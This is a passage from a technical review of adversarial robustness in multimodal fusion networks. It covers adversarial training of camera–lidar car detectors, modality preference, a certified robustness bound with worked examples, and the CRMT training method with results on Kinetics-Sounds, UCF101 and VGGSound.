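Whole-image training was the most damaging. It cut early fusion's clean score on Waymo from 0.361 to 0.200. The late-fusion detector drew a box that contained the car in front but was far too large to be much use for judging where the car ended. Robustness to image attacks often fell as well, although the training was meant to improve it. Yet the same kind of training made the image-only detector more robust to attacks of up to 5 pixel levels, so the method can work when there is only one sensor.

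Adversarial training on images did help against a less informed attacker. Wang and colleagues computed the perturbation on the image-only detector and applied it to the fusion detectors. The fusion detectors that had this training were clearly more robust than those without it.

Training against lidar attacks worked better. It made early fusion clearly more robust to whole-lidar attacks, whether the training attacks covered all the points or only those on cars. It also reduced clean accuracy less. On clean data, early fusion scored 0.301 after whole-lidar training and 0.338 after car-only training, while late fusion scored 0.295 and 0.331. But the undefended detector was already quite robust to lidar attacks confined to cars, which a real attacker could more plausibly carry out, and every adversarially trained version did worse against them.

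Adversarial training on one sensor could make the detector less robust to attacks on the other, an effect Wang and colleagues call a cross-channel externality. Whole-image training sharply reduced robustness to lidar attacks, and car-only image training reduced it less. Lidar training reduced robustness to image attacks by a smaller amount, except that the late-fusion detector with car-only lidar training withstood image attacks as well as before.

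Some of this harm may come from the detector getting worse overall. The trained detector scores 0.200 on clean data, so it cannot score higher under a properly executed attack. If the undefended detector still scores above 0.200 under a mild lidar attack, the trained one will look less robust even if the attack does not lower its score. A larger drop from the clean score would be needed to show that training made the detector more vulnerable to lidar attacks, but that drop is hard to measure precisely because the robustness results are mostly curves without exact figures.

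The clean losses were smaller on KITTI, where Wang and colleagues found mostly the same pattern of robustness.

| Clean precision on KITTI | Image only | Lidar only | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.441 | 0.323 | 0.478 | 0.450 |
| Whole image attacked | 0.346 | – | 0.411 | 0.403 |
| Image attacked on cars only | 0.380 | – | 0.441 | 0.422 |
| Whole lidar attacked | – | 0.259 | 0.398 | 0.403 |
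| Lidar attacked on cars only | – | 0.274 | 0.412 | 0.417 |
| Both attacked, whole input | – | – | 0.424 | 0.405 |
| Both attacked on cars only | – | – | 0.446 | 0.428 |

They also tested AVOD, a two-stage detector that sees the lidar points as a map from above. Training it against attacks on one sensor made it slightly more robust to attacks on that sensor and less robust to attacks on the other. Some later evidence comes from outside driving. Zhang and colleagues tested four training methods in 2025, and with three of them, attacking only the most vulnerable input during training gave less protection against attacks on all inputs than attacking every input did.

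### Training on both sensors at once

Attacking both sensors at every training step, instead of only one, recovered some of the lost robustness. The early-fusion detector became modestly more robust than the undefended one to whole-image and whole-lidar attacks. Late fusion was still less robust to image attacks than it was without adversarial training. Every jointly trained fusion detector was also less robust than its undefended version to lidar attacks confined to cars.

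Joint training worked best on AVOD. Compared with training on lidar alone, it made the detector far more robust to image attacks and left its robustness to lidar attacks about the same. Even so, Wang and colleagues concluded that joint training does not significantly improve robustness to single-sensor attacks. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites their study for the harm to other inputs and presents joint training as their countermeasure, which makes it sound more successful than it was.

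Wang and colleagues credit joint training to Taewan Kim and Joydeep Ghosh's 2019 paper, *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, but Kim and Ghosh treat adding noise to all sources at once as the standard method and try to improve on it. They add random noise to one source at a time and train on whichever noisy version gives the largest loss. This is the single-modality training objective with random noise in place of an attack. They compared the two methods on AVOD, using KITTI's easiest category of cars. Each method has two scores under heavy noise, one for each sensor affected. The worst-sensor column in the table gives the lower score, and the gap is the difference between the two.

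| Training | Clean | Worst sensor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Features averaged** | | | |
| Clean data only | 76.4 | 47.4 | 26.7 |
| Noise on both sensors at once | 76.0 | 61.5 | 14.5 |
| Noise on one sensor at a time | 76.3 | 71.7 | 3.7 |
| **Learned fusion layer** | | | |
| Clean data only | 77.8 | 62.0 | 3.8 |
| Noise on both sensors at once | 75.0 | 74.2 | 1.5 |
| Noise on one sensor at a time | 74.3 | 68.2 | 4.6 |

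When AVOD averages the two sensors' features, training with noise on one sensor at a time raises the weaker sensor's score by 24 points. The other sensor's score (the worst score plus the gap) stays at about 75, so the gap narrows because the weaker sensor improves. With Kim and Ghosh's own fusion layer, which learns how to mix the features, training with noise on both sensors worked better, so the best training method depends on how the network combines its inputs.

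Kim and Ghosh also analysed attacks on a linear classifier and concluded that joint training protects against single-source attacks just as well, unless one source's own features outweigh the other's by more than the weight of the shared features. That conclusion overstates the protection from joint training. The earlier invented example has weight 3 on source 1's own feature, 1 on source 2's own feature and 2 on the feature they share. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, an attack of size $\epsilon$ shifts the output by up to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights it passes through. If the model splits the shared weight equally, an attack can shift the output by $4\epsilon$ through source 1 and $2\epsilon$ through source 2. Moving all the shared weight to source 2 makes both shifts $3\epsilon$, which lowers the worst case.

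A joint attack shifts the output by $6\epsilon$ under either split. The joint loss is therefore the same for both and does not push training towards the safer split, whereas one-at-a-time training does. This may partly explain why joint training gained so little on Waymo, but Wang and colleagues did not test one-at-a-time adversarial training, so their results don't show whether it would help.

In that kind of training, random noise protects a detector much less than attacks do. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, attacked AVOD through the image alone and hid 94% of the vehicles it had detected. Training with noise on one sensor at a time reduced the share hidden to 87%, and adding the learned fusion layer reduced it to 80%. Adversarial training reduced it to 63% but also lowered precision on clean inputs.

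### Did the detector learn to lean on lidar?

Modality preference could explain why training against attacks on one sensor makes attacks on the other more damaging. If the image is unreliable throughout training, the network may learn to depend on lidar, so attacks on lidar do more damage. Training against lidar attacks would instead make the network depend more on the camera.

This fits AVOD, where robustness increased for attacks on the trained sensor and decreased for attacks on the other. It also fits lidar training in the early-fusion YOLO detector, which became more robust to whole-lidar attacks and less robust to image attacks. It fits image training less well. A detector that depends less on the image should be less affected by image attacks, but robustness to those attacks often fell.

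The early-fusion detector may have shifted towards lidar on both datasets, but that cannot fully explain its clean score on Waymo. If it had stopped using the camera entirely, it could have matched the lidar-only detector's 0.238, and image attacks would have had no effect. After whole-image training it scored 0.200, so it had lost more than the camera's contribution. On KITTI it scored 0.411, well above the lidar-only detector's 0.323, so the camera was still contributing substantially there.

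A direct test would remove each sensor before and after adversarial training and compare the drops in performance. Wang and colleagues did not do this. In their original 2020 experiments, they had switched off each sensor, but only in small networks that decided whether there was a car ahead and had no adversarial training. The image dominated in those networks.

On KITTI, the early-fusion detector was so robust to lidar attacks that they suspected it made little use of lidar. But the robustness may also come from the depth map. As they note when discussing AVOD, projecting the points and filling the spaces between them smooths out part of the attack. A detector could therefore use lidar heavily and still be hard to attack through it.

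A detector can also rely mostly on lidar and still be vulnerable to attacks on the image. Park and colleagues gave AVOD the image from one scene and the lidar points from another, pairing 600 scenes in every combination. The predicted boxes matched the lidar scene in 91% of cases, yet attacks on the image alone hid 94% of vehicles. A network that shifts its reliance to lidar may therefore gain no protection against image attacks, so the failure of adversarial training on images is weaker evidence against the preference explanation.

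Newer detectors behave similarly. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six camera–lidar detectors through the camera, which contributes less than lidar to 3D detection. All six were vulnerable to a printed pattern on the target object, which cut the object's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. A pattern on the road affected only two detectors, but it reduced the mean average precision of one from 0.824 to 0.353. In the camera–radar systems that Zhou and colleagues tested, by contrast, the camera was both the more damaging sensor to attack and the one the networks depended on most. Neither the six detectors nor the camera–radar systems had been adversarially trained, so these results cannot show whether such training changes how much a network relies on each sensor.

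### Or was the training attack unrealistic?

Wang and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a form of overfitting to the attack. The attacker used in training can alter every pixel, including the sky, which makes it more powerful than any attacker likely to exist. They argue that training against it makes the detector too cautious, as with the oversized box.

Training with attacks confined to the car reduced clean accuracy less than training with attacks on the whole input in every KITTI comparison, and it did less harm to the other sensor. In joint training, detectors trained only on car-only attacks were almost always more robust, even against attacks on the whole input, which surprised Wang and colleagues.

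But "overfitting" is an odd name for this, because a network that overfits to an attack should at least resist that attack, and whole-image training often failed against whole-image attacks. The detector seems instead to have been unable to learn the task well under such strong perturbations. Too little training is an unlikely cause, because a much longer schedule did not improve robustness. Car-only attacks are more realistic, but they are also weaker because they change fewer pixels or points. The comparison cannot separate these two effects, though whole-image training with a smaller budget would help.

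The roof-object study shows that adversarial training of a camera–lidar detector can work when the attack is physically plausible. Tu and colleagues trained against an object that appeared consistently in both sensors' data, updating the object five times for every update to the detector. The attack's success rate fell from 49.8% to 15.0%, while average precision on clean data fell by about half a point. Adding layers that filter noise from the image features lowered the success rate further, to 10.8%.

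This fits the argument about realism, but the object was also a weaker attack, because one design had to work on every car in every scene. Tu and colleagues tested the adversarially trained detector only against objects designed to fool both sensors at once. Before adversarial training, an object aimed at the lidar branch alone had succeeded 15.3% of the time, but they did not report its success rate afterwards.

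## A robustness bound that depends on modality preference

The camera–lidar experiments could not separate how much a detector relied on a sensor from how easily an attack disturbed that sensor. In 2024 work on modality preference, Yang and colleagues combined both quantities in one formula for late-fusion networks with a linear classifier. The formula gives a certificate, which is a proved lower bound on the perturbation needed to change a prediction. It can also be used to calculate how evenly a network should use its inputs, and equal use is often not best.

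### Margins, integration factors and Lipschitz constants

Take a Kinetics-Sounds clip of someone chopping wood. Call the correct class $y$, and let $j$ be a rival class, such as playing the guitar. The network's score for each class is an audio part plus a video part plus a bias, so its lead for the correct class is

$$f_y(x)-f_j(x)=(W^a_y-W^a_j)\,\varphi^a(x^a)+(W^v_y-W^v_j)\,\varphi^v(x^v)+b_y-b_j$$

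where $W^a_y$ is the row of the audio block that belongs to class $y$. The network prefers the correct class to this rival as long as the lead is positive.

Yang and colleagues split the audio term into two factors:

$$c_a=\|W^a_y-W^a_j\|_2,\qquad \zeta_a=\frac{(W^a_y-W^a_j)\,\varphi^a(x^a)}{c_a}$$

The points where audio scores the two classes equally form a flat boundary in the space of audio features. The margin $\zeta_a$ is the distance from that boundary to the clip's features, positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong side. The integration factor $c_a$ is the weight with which the margin enters the decision. Video has a margin $\zeta_v$ and a factor $c_v$ of its own, and with $\beta=b_y-b_j$ the lead becomes

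$$f_y(x)-f_j(x)=c_a\zeta_a+c_v\zeta_v+\beta$$

The bias difference $\beta$ does not depend on the clip. If it increases the lead for a clip of wood-chopping, it decreases the lead for a clip of guitar-playing by the same amount. Yang and colleagues leave it out of their discussion of preference.

As an invented example, suppose the clip has an audio margin of 4 and a video margin of 1.5, with $c_a=1$, $c_v=0.4$ and $\beta=0$. The lead is then $4+0.6=4.6$, nearly all of it from audio.

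How fast an attack can reduce that lead depends on the encoders. The Lipschitz constant $\tau_a$ is the most the audio margin can change per unit of perturbation:

$$|\zeta_a(x^a)-\zeta_a(x^a+\delta_a)|\le\tau_a\|\delta_a\|_2$$

If $\tau_a=2$ and $\tau_v=0.5$, a perturbation of a given size can move the audio margin four times as far as the video margin. The vulnerability indicator $\eta=c\,\tau$ multiplies $\tau$ by the integration factor $c$. It measures how far a perturbation of size 1 can move the lead through one modality, which in the example is 2 for audio and 0.2 for video.

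### The proof

An attack must reduce the lead to zero before it can change the network's prediction to the rival, and the proof works backwards from that tie.

1. At the tie the lead is zero, so the original lead equals everything the attack took away. The biases cancel:

$$f_y(x)-f_j(x)=c_a\big[\zeta_a(x^a)-\zeta_a(x^a+\delta_a)\big]+c_v\big[\zeta_v(x^v)-\zeta_v(x^v+\delta_v)\big]$$

2. The Lipschitz constants limit how much each margin can lose, so the lead is at most $\eta_a\|\delta_a\|_2+\eta_v\|\delta_v\|_2$.

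3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. Applied to $(\eta_a,\eta_v)$ and $(\|\delta_a\|_2,\|\delta_v\|_2)$, it shows that the sum in step 2 is at most $\sqrt{\eta_a^2+\eta_v^2}\;\|\delta\|_2$, where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the length of the whole perturbation across both inputs.

4. Dividing gives the smallest joint attack that could reach the tie:

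$$\|\delta\|_2\ \ge\ \frac{c_a\zeta_a+c_v\zeta_v+\beta}{\sqrt{\eta_a^2+\eta_v^2}}$$

If the attacker changes only modality $m$, the other term in step 2 is zero and Cauchy–Schwarz is unnecessary:

$$\|\delta_m\|_2\ \ge\ \frac{c_a\zeta_a+c_v\zeta_v+\beta}{\eta_m}$$

The example clip can therefore withstand any audio perturbation smaller than $4.6/2=2.3$ and any video perturbation smaller than $4.6/0.2=23$. Its joint radius is 2.29.

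In the longer middle part of the published proof, Yang and colleagues show that the smallest successful attack never raises either margin. They use this to remove the absolute-value signs from the Lipschitz condition. The bound holds without this step, because a number is never larger than its absolute value. The result also implies that an attacker whose perturbation raised one margin could always succeed with a smaller perturbation by leaving that input unchanged.

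These radii are exact if both encoders are linear, because an attacker can then reduce each margin at the full rate $\tau$ until the classes tie. In a deep encoder, the rate varies with the input, so the true radius may be much larger than the bound.

Yang and colleagues extend the formula to more modalities by adding a term for each one. Their extension to middle fusion changes more. Each branch there reads both inputs, so an attack on the audio can move the video margin too, and the indicator for audio becomes

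$$\eta_a=c_a\tau_{aa}+c_v\tau_{va}$$

where $\tau_{va}$ is the most the video margin can change per unit of audio perturbation. In late fusion, a network can protect itself from audio attacks by putting less weight on audio. In middle fusion that reduces only the first term, and the attack can still act through the video branch.

### How preference lowers the radius

Modality preference reduces the numerator because the encoder for the neglected modality stops learning early and its margin stays small. All the radii share this numerator, so a poor video encoder makes the network easier to attack through audio as well. If the example's video margin rose from 1.5 to 4 and nothing else changed, the audio radius would rise only from 2.3 to 2.8, because the network gives video little weight.

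Preference can also enlarge the denominator. Yang and colleagues argue that the preferred modality receives a larger integration factor, which amplifies any change in its margin. This does the most harm when the preferred modality is also fragile. When $\eta_a$ is much larger than $\eta_v$, the joint radius is almost the same as the audio radius (2.29 against 2.3 in the example), so the attacker gains almost nothing by also perturbing the video.

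For an ordinary jointly trained network on Kinetics-Sounds, Yang and colleagues plotted the indicator for each modality and the share of clips that were safe from single-modality perturbations of each size. In these plots, audio was the more vulnerable input, which agrees with their PGD attacks. But with only two modalities, an uninformative indicator would pick the right one half the time. The formula also supports their inference less strongly than they suggest, because a smaller lower bound for audio does not prove that audio attacks succeed with smaller perturbations. The bound may be further below the true value for audio than for video.

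The integration factor on its own is a poor measure of preference. If an engineer doubles every audio feature and halves the audio weights, the network's outputs stay the same, but the audio integration factor $c_a$ halves while $\zeta_a$ and $\tau_a$ double. The claim that the preferred modality has the larger factor therefore makes sense only if both encoders produce features on a similar scale. This rescaling does not change the indicator $\eta_a$ or the contribution $c_a\zeta_a$, so researchers can safely compare those between modalities.

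For the same reason, a larger margin does not always mean a more robust network. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to networks that take a weighted average of each modality's class scores, with weights that sum to one. The margin is now the difference between a modality's scores for the two classes, and the weights replace the integration factors. Gong and colleagues conclude that larger margins lead to greater robustness, and they train the stronger modality to help the weaker one rule out wrong classes. But their conclusion depends on the Lipschitz constants staying the same. If training doubles all of a modality's scores, it doubles both the margin and the Lipschitz constant, and that modality is no harder to attack than before. They tested their method with random noise and blanked-out text, not with worst-case attacks, so their experiments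 do not show whether training made the modalities harder to attack or only scaled up their scores.

### Which balance is best

Dividing a modality's margin by its Lipschitz constant removes the problem of scale. The ratio $\rho=\zeta/\tau$ is the radius the modality would have if the decision depended on it alone. In the example, the ratio is 2 for audio and 3 for video, so video is the more robust modality even though the network neglects it.

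The best balance between the modalities follows from Yang and colleagues' bound, although they did not calculate it. With $\beta=0$, $c_a=1$, and the margins and Lipschitz constants fixed, only the weight on video varies. Changing this weight is equivalent to multiplying the video block of a trained classifier by a constant.

| Weight on video, $c_v$ | What is balanced | Radius, audio attacked | Radius, video attacked | Radius, joint attack |
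|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Nothing (audio preferred) | 2.3 | 23 | 2.29 |
| 2.67 | Contributions, $c\zeta$ | 4 | 6 | 3.33 |
| 4 | Indicators, $\eta$ | 5 | 5 | 3.54 |
| 6 | Nothing (best joint radius) | 6.5 | 4.33 | 3.61 |
| 20 | Nothing (video preferred) | 17 | 3.4 | 3.33 |

The smaller of the two single-modality radii is largest when the indicators are equal. To see why this holds in general, let $t=\eta_v/\eta_a$ and divide the lead by each indicator:

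$$r_a=\rho_a+t\,\rho_v,\qquad r_v=\rho_v+\frac{\rho_a}{t}$$

Putting more weight on video raises $t$, which increases the audio radius and decreases the video radius. At $t=1$ both radii equal $\rho_a+\rho_v$, which is 5 here. If both margins are positive, any other value of $t$ makes one radius smaller than that sum.

The joint radius has a different optimum. In terms of $\rho$ it is

$$r_{\text{joint}}=\frac{\eta_a\rho_a+\eta_v\rho_v}{\sqrt{\eta_a^2+\eta_v^2}}$$

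which is the length of $(\rho_a,\rho_v)$ as measured along the direction of $(\eta_a,\eta_v)$. It is greatest when the two vectors point the same way, so $\eta$ should be proportional to $\rho$, and $c$ to $\zeta/\tau^2$. The best joint radius is then $\sqrt{\rho_a^2+\rho_v^2}$, or 3.61. In the example, a designer who aims for this optimum instead of equal indicators gains only 0.07 in joint radius and gives up 0.67 in the worst single-modality radius.

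Equal contributions, where each modality supplies half of the lead, are perhaps the most intuitive form of balance. The single-modality radii are then $2\rho_a$ and $2\rho_v$, which are 4 and 6 in the example. This choice is optimal for either kind of attack only when $\rho_a=\rho_v$. Otherwise, equal contributions give the modality with the larger margin the smaller indicator, because it needs less weight to supply its half, whereas the joint optimum gives it the larger one.

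At $c_v=20$, video has replaced audio as the more vulnerable input. The audio radius is more than seven times its original value, but the video radius is only 3.4, smaller than either radius at $c_v=4$.

The ratio of the indicators, $\eta_v/\eta_a$, which Yang and colleagues plot to compare training methods, isn't enough by itself to detect this kind of loss. It equals the audio radius divided by the video radius, so it shows which input is weaker and by what factor, but a network with radii of 5 and 5 has the same ratio as one with radii of 0.5 and 0.5. A ratio may therefore move closer to 1 because the larger radius shrank.

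### When more balance makes the network easier to attack

The example network's worst single-modality radius never drops below the original 2.3, however much weight the network puts on video, because with video alone it would withstand a perturbation of size 3. This no longer holds if the video encoder is fragile, for example if $\tau_v$ is 4 instead of 0.5, so that $\rho_v$ is only 0.375.

At $c_v=0.4$, the network's robustness radius is 2.3 on audio and 2.88 on video. Equalising the contributions raises the audio radius to 4 but lowers the video radius to 0.75, so the worst-case radius falls to about a third of its original value. The largest worst-case radius any weighting could achieve is 2.375, at $c_v=0.5$, and the original network was already close to that even though it drew 87% of its lead from audio. Strong reliance on one modality is therefore not enough to show that rebalancing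 would help.

Increasing the video weight $c_v$ also shrinks both single-modality radii when the video margin is negative, that is, when the picture favours the wrong class. The integration factor is the same for every clip compared on a given pair of classes, so a weight that protects clips with clear pictures may make clips with misleading pictures less robust. The best weight for a whole dataset is a compromise between these two groups.

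With three or more modalities, equal indicators still maximise the worst single-modality radius, and the maximum is the sum of all the $\rho$ values. If each modality alone could withstand only a tiny perturbation, no choice of weights will certify the network against a much larger one. This may be true of the kitchen-action networks, which failed under an attack on any one of their three inputs.

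The analysis so far holds the encoders fixed, but most rebalancing methods retrain them. CRMT, which Yang and colleagues built on the bound, changes both the margins and the weights. Retraining can raise a margin and still make the network less robust. Suppose that in the balanced version of the example, with $c_v=4$ and both radii at 5, further training doubles the video margin to 3 but triples $\tau_v$ to 1.5. The audio radius rises to 8 and the video radius falls to 2.67. Even after adjusting the weights again, the smaller radius could not exceed 4, compared with 5 before the further training.

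One set of measurements suggests that retraining can avoid this trade-off. In *SAGG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated the encoders' Lipschitz constants and the average lead over the nearest rival for three networks on Kinetics-Sounds. One was trained jointly in the ordinary way, one with GMML, which rebalances the modalities' gradients, and one with their own method, which skips training clips that seem to have a corrupted input.

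| Training | Average lead | Audio encoder | Video encoder | Estimated joint radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.82 | 8.74 | 6.31 | 0.073 |
| GMML | 2.41 | 6.52 | 5.18 | 0.126 |
| SAGG | 2.67 | 4.83 | 4.26 | 0.185 |

With GMML, the lead grew while both encoders became less sensitive. Sensitivity fell more in the audio encoder, which narrowed the difference between the two. The radius in the last column is the size of perturbation the network should withstand in both inputs at once. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the three methods with random noise and missing inputs but did not attack the networks, so it is unknown whether accuracy under attack would improve in the same order.

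### Why the reported radii are estimates

The theorem compares the correct class with a single rival, which Yang and colleagues call the closest class in the statement and the runner-up in the proof. An attacker may be able to reach a different class first, because the integration factors and Lipschitz constants differ between pairs of classes. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 2 with an indicator of 1, and leads a third class by 3 with an indicator of 3. The radius is 2 for the runner-up but only 1 for the third class, so an attack of size 1.5 might succeed. A full certificate needs the smallest radius over all wrong classes, which takes 30 calculations per clip for a dataset with 31 actions.

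Zhang, Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using a constant that covers every class. For the same kind of network, they define $L_m=\|W^m\|\,\ell_m$, where $\ell_m$ is the encoder's Lipschitz constant and $\|W^m\|$ is the most that modality's block of classifier weights can stretch a feature vector. If an attack changes only modality $m$, the prediction is safe up to a radius of

$$\frac{f_y(x)-\max_{k\ne y}f_k(x)}{2L_m}$$

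The factor of 2 accounts for an attack that might lower the correct score and raise a wrong one at the same time. This bound is simpler but more pessimistic than one that checks the classes one at a time. The difference between two rows of the block has norm at most $\sqrt2\,\|W^m\|$, so checking each class separately, with the same encoder constants, would give a radius at least 1.4 times as large.

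Both results are guarantees only if the Lipschitz constants used are at least as large as the true ones everywhere within the radius. Yang and colleagues do not say how they obtained $\tau$ for their plots, only that it is computationally demanding to determine for the margin between two classes. Their reported indicators and safe shares should therefore be treated as estimates, even though the theorem is proven.

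The usual way to estimate a Lipschitz constant tends to underestimate it, which makes a network look more robust than it is. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used power iteration, which repeatedly applies the encoder's matrix of derivatives to find the direction in which the encoder stretches small changes the most. At best, this finds the steepest slope at one clip. The encoder may be steeper a short distance away, in which case the estimated constant is too small and the radius too large. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call the values in the last column of the table certified radii, but these values are not guarantees because they are calculated from estimated constants.

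A safe alternative is to multiply the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input. For ordinary residual networks, the kind of encoder used in both studies, quick bounds like this are loose, and the resulting radius may be too small to be useful. Designers can instead build a known Lipschitz bound into the whole network. *Enhancing Certified Robustness* (2025) describes image classifiers built this way, which can certify an image in a single forward pass. With such encoders, $\eta$ would be a proved limit on the effect of an attack.

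Even a reliable $\tau$ would depend on the units of each input. The joint radius measures the length of a single vector containing both inputs, so it treats a change of 1 in the soundtrack as equivalent to a change of 1 in the frames. Dividing every audio value by ten and adjusting the encoder to match leaves the network's decisions unchanged but makes $\tau_a$ and $\eta_a$ ten times larger. Equal indicators are therefore the best balance only if the attacker has the same budget for each input, measured in the network's units.

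Step 2 of the proof already handles separate budgets. No joint attack within budgets $\epsilon_a$ and $\epsilon_v$ can bring the correct class level with this rival as long as

$$\eta_a\epsilon_a+\eta_v\epsilon_v<c_a\zeta_a+c_v\zeta_v+\beta$$

For single-modality attacks, the best balance makes $\eta_a\epsilon_a$ equal to $\eta_v\epsilon_v$. If the attacker in the original example can change the audio twice as much as the video, the right weight on video is 8 instead of 4, which gives radii of 8 for audio and 4 for video. *MMCert* (2024) also addresses attacks on several modalities at once, but it certifies robustness by sub-sampling the inputs, so it needs no Lipschitz constant.

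## Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training and its results

The bound suggests that a late-fusion network can be made harder to attack by enlarging the margins or by changing how much each modality counts in the decision. In an ordinary network both depend on the same classifier weights, so an update that improves one can make the other worse. CRMT, which Yang and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024, separates the two and trains them in turn. Combined with adversarial training, it did much better on Kinetics-Sounds than adversarial training alone, though much of the gain came from higher clean accuracy. On the other two main datasets, accuracy under a joint attack hardly changed.

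### Separating the margins from the weights

CRMT gives every class $k$ a vector $u_{m,k}$ in each modality $m$. Each vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the vectors of all the other classes in that modality. The modality's score for the class is

$$s_{m,k}(x)=u_{m,k}\cdot\varphi^m(x^m)$$

and the network multiplies each score by a weight $a_{m,k}$ before adding them up:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_m a_{m,k}\,s_{m,k}(x)+b_k$$

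Kinetics-Sounds has 31 classes and two modalities, so there are 62 of these weights. Because each class has its own pair, the network can rely on sound to recognise an instrument and on the picture to recognise a quieter action.

Perpendicular vectors of length 1 are always $\sqrt2$ apart, so the classifier cannot give a modality more influence by moving its class vectors further apart. The weights $a$ control that influence instead. An encoder can still increase its modality's influence by producing longer feature vectors, which causes a problem in step 1.

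The new design also needs fewer Lipschitz constants. The earlier bound uses one for every pair of classes, which makes 465 per modality on Kinetics-Sounds. CRMT uses one for every class, $\tau_{m,k}$, the most that $s_{m,k}$ can change per unit of perturbation. With $j$ as the closest rival to the correct class $y$, the bound on a joint attack becomes

$$r(x)=\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_m\big(a_{m,y}\tau_{m,y}+a_{m,j}\tau_{m,j}\big)^2}}$$

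The denominator is based on the assumption that one perturbation can lower the correct class's score and raise the rival's, both at the full rate. This makes the bound easier to compute than one based on pairs of classes, but usually more pessimistic, because most perturbations can't do both at that rate.

### Step 1: enlarging the smallest margin

The first step trains the encoders, the class vectors and the weights together. Its loss is the usual cross-entropy plus a multiple of a second term, $L_1$, which depends only on each modality's own scores, not on the weights. A margin is now the difference $s_{m,y}-s_{m,k}$ between a modality's score for the correct class and its score for a wrong one. For each clip, $L_1$ is meant to raise the smallest of these margins across both modalities and all wrong classes.

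A loss built on the exact minimum would train one modality against one wrong class at a time and could switch abruptly between them. Yang and colleagues use a smooth approximation instead, averaged over $N$ training clips:

$$L_1=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\left(\sum_m\frac{\sum_{k\ne y_i}\exp\big(s_{m,k}(x_i)\big)}{\exp\big(s_{m,y_i}(x_i)\big)}\right)$$

Each fraction is a sum of terms $\exp\big(-(s_{m,y}-s_{m,k})\big)$, one for each wrong class. The smallest margin produces the largest term, which dominates the sum if the other margins are much larger. Taking the logarithm returns the sum to the scale of the margins. If $g$ is a clip's smallest margin and there are $K$ classes, the clip's loss lies between $-g$ and $-g+\log\big(2(K-1)\big)$. For Kinetics-Sounds, these limits differ by $\log 60$, or about 4.1. Minimising $L_1$ therefore raises the smallest margin when it is well below the rest,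 and raises several margins together when they are close.

The final formula in the paper's appendix is the one to use when implementing the loss. The line before it has the fraction upside down, so it approximates the larger of the two modalities' margins, and training on it would help the modality that is already ahead.

In the earlier example of modality imbalance, audio favoured the correct one of two classes by 4 and video by only 0.2, and cross-entropy passed an error of about 0.015 to the video encoder. For the same clip, $L_1$ is $\log(e^{-4}+e^{-0.2})$, or $-0.18$, close to the $-0.2$ it approximates. About 98% of its gradient goes to the video scores, so the video encoder keeps learning even though audio already determines the prediction.

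Unlike the cross-entropy gradient, this gradient does not shrink as the margins grow. Once both modalities favour the correct class over every other class, training can keep lowering $L_1$ just by making the features larger. That raises the Lipschitz constants in proportion, so the network is no harder to attack. $L_1$ does not limit those constants, so a lower $L_1$ is not evidence of robustness.

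$L_1$ also pushes hardest on the weaker input when that input is uninformative, for example when someone has dubbed music over the action, so the encoder may learn to fit noise. In SAGG, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues instead compare the length of each feature vector with a running average for its modality, and leave the whole clip out of the update if either length is abnormal. They do this because the encoders share an output error, so one corrupted input can distort the training of both.

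When Gong and colleagues made the weaker modality, video, copy audio's whole prediction, video began to misclassify clips that it had previously got right and audio had got wrong. $L_1$ avoids this problem because it trains each modality on the correct label.

### Step 2: adjusting the weights

The second step freezes the encoders and class vectors and changes only the weights $a$ to raise the average of $r(x)$ over the training clips. Larger features bring no advantage here because the bound divides by the Lipschitz constants.

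Since $r(x)$ measures resistance to a joint attack, raising it does not necessarily give the best protection against an attack on a single modality. In the previous section's example, the weight with the best joint radius made video the weaker input, and a smaller weight gave better protection against single-modality attacks. The average of $r(x)$ can also rise because already safe clips become safer, while vulnerable clips do not improve.

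"Certifiable" in the name refers to this bound. However, Yang and colleagues evaluated CRMT mainly by its accuracy under attack, which is not a guarantee of robustness.

### Joint attacks on three datasets

Yang and colleagues tested CRMT on Kinetics-Sounds, UCF101 and VGGSound. For Kinetics-Sounds, the network received the sound and three frames from each of about 22,000 clips. UCF101 has 13,320 clips of 101 actions, and the network received one colour frame and ten optical flow frames. VGGSound has 309 classes, and the network received the sound and one frame. Each modality had its own ResNet18 encoder (a small standard image network), and the network joined the two feature vectors before classification.

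The attacks were PGD and the one-step fast gradient method, both under the $\ell_2$ norm, with size 0.5 for joint attacks and 1.0 for single-modality attacks. CRMT-AT combines CRMT with adversarial training, so the fairest comparison is with adversarial training alone.

| Accuracy (%) | Kinetics-Sounds, clean | Kinetics-Sounds, joint PGD | UCF101, clean | UCF101, joint PGD | VGGSound, clean | VGGSound, joint PGD |
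|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.3 | 26.8 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 49.6 | 5.6 |
| Adversarial training alone | 65.6 | 50.7 | 72.8 | 59.8 | 50.9 | 40.9 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 46.8 | 78.9 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 12.4 |
| CRMT-AT | 76.2 | 60.2 | 75.9 | 60.2 | 53.8 | 41.4 |

Adding CRMT to adversarial training raised accuracy under joint PGD by 9.5 points on Kinetics-Sounds, 0.4 on UCF101 and 0.5 on VGGSound. The VGGSound test set has 13,954 clips, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the gain there could be due to chance.

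Compared with adversarial training alone, CRMT-AT raised clean accuracy more than accuracy under attack on all three datasets. On UCF101, the attack lowered accuracy by 13.0 points for the network with adversarial training alone and by 15.7 points for CRMT-AT. CRMT-AT is more accurate in both conditions, but most of its advantage on clean UCF101 and VGGSound clips disappears under attack.

CRMT without adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone on every dataset. The difference was only 3.9 points on Kinetics-Sounds, but 16.5 on UCF101 and 28.5 on VGGSound. Balancing the modalities is a poor substitute for adversarial training, at least on UCF101 and VGGSound.

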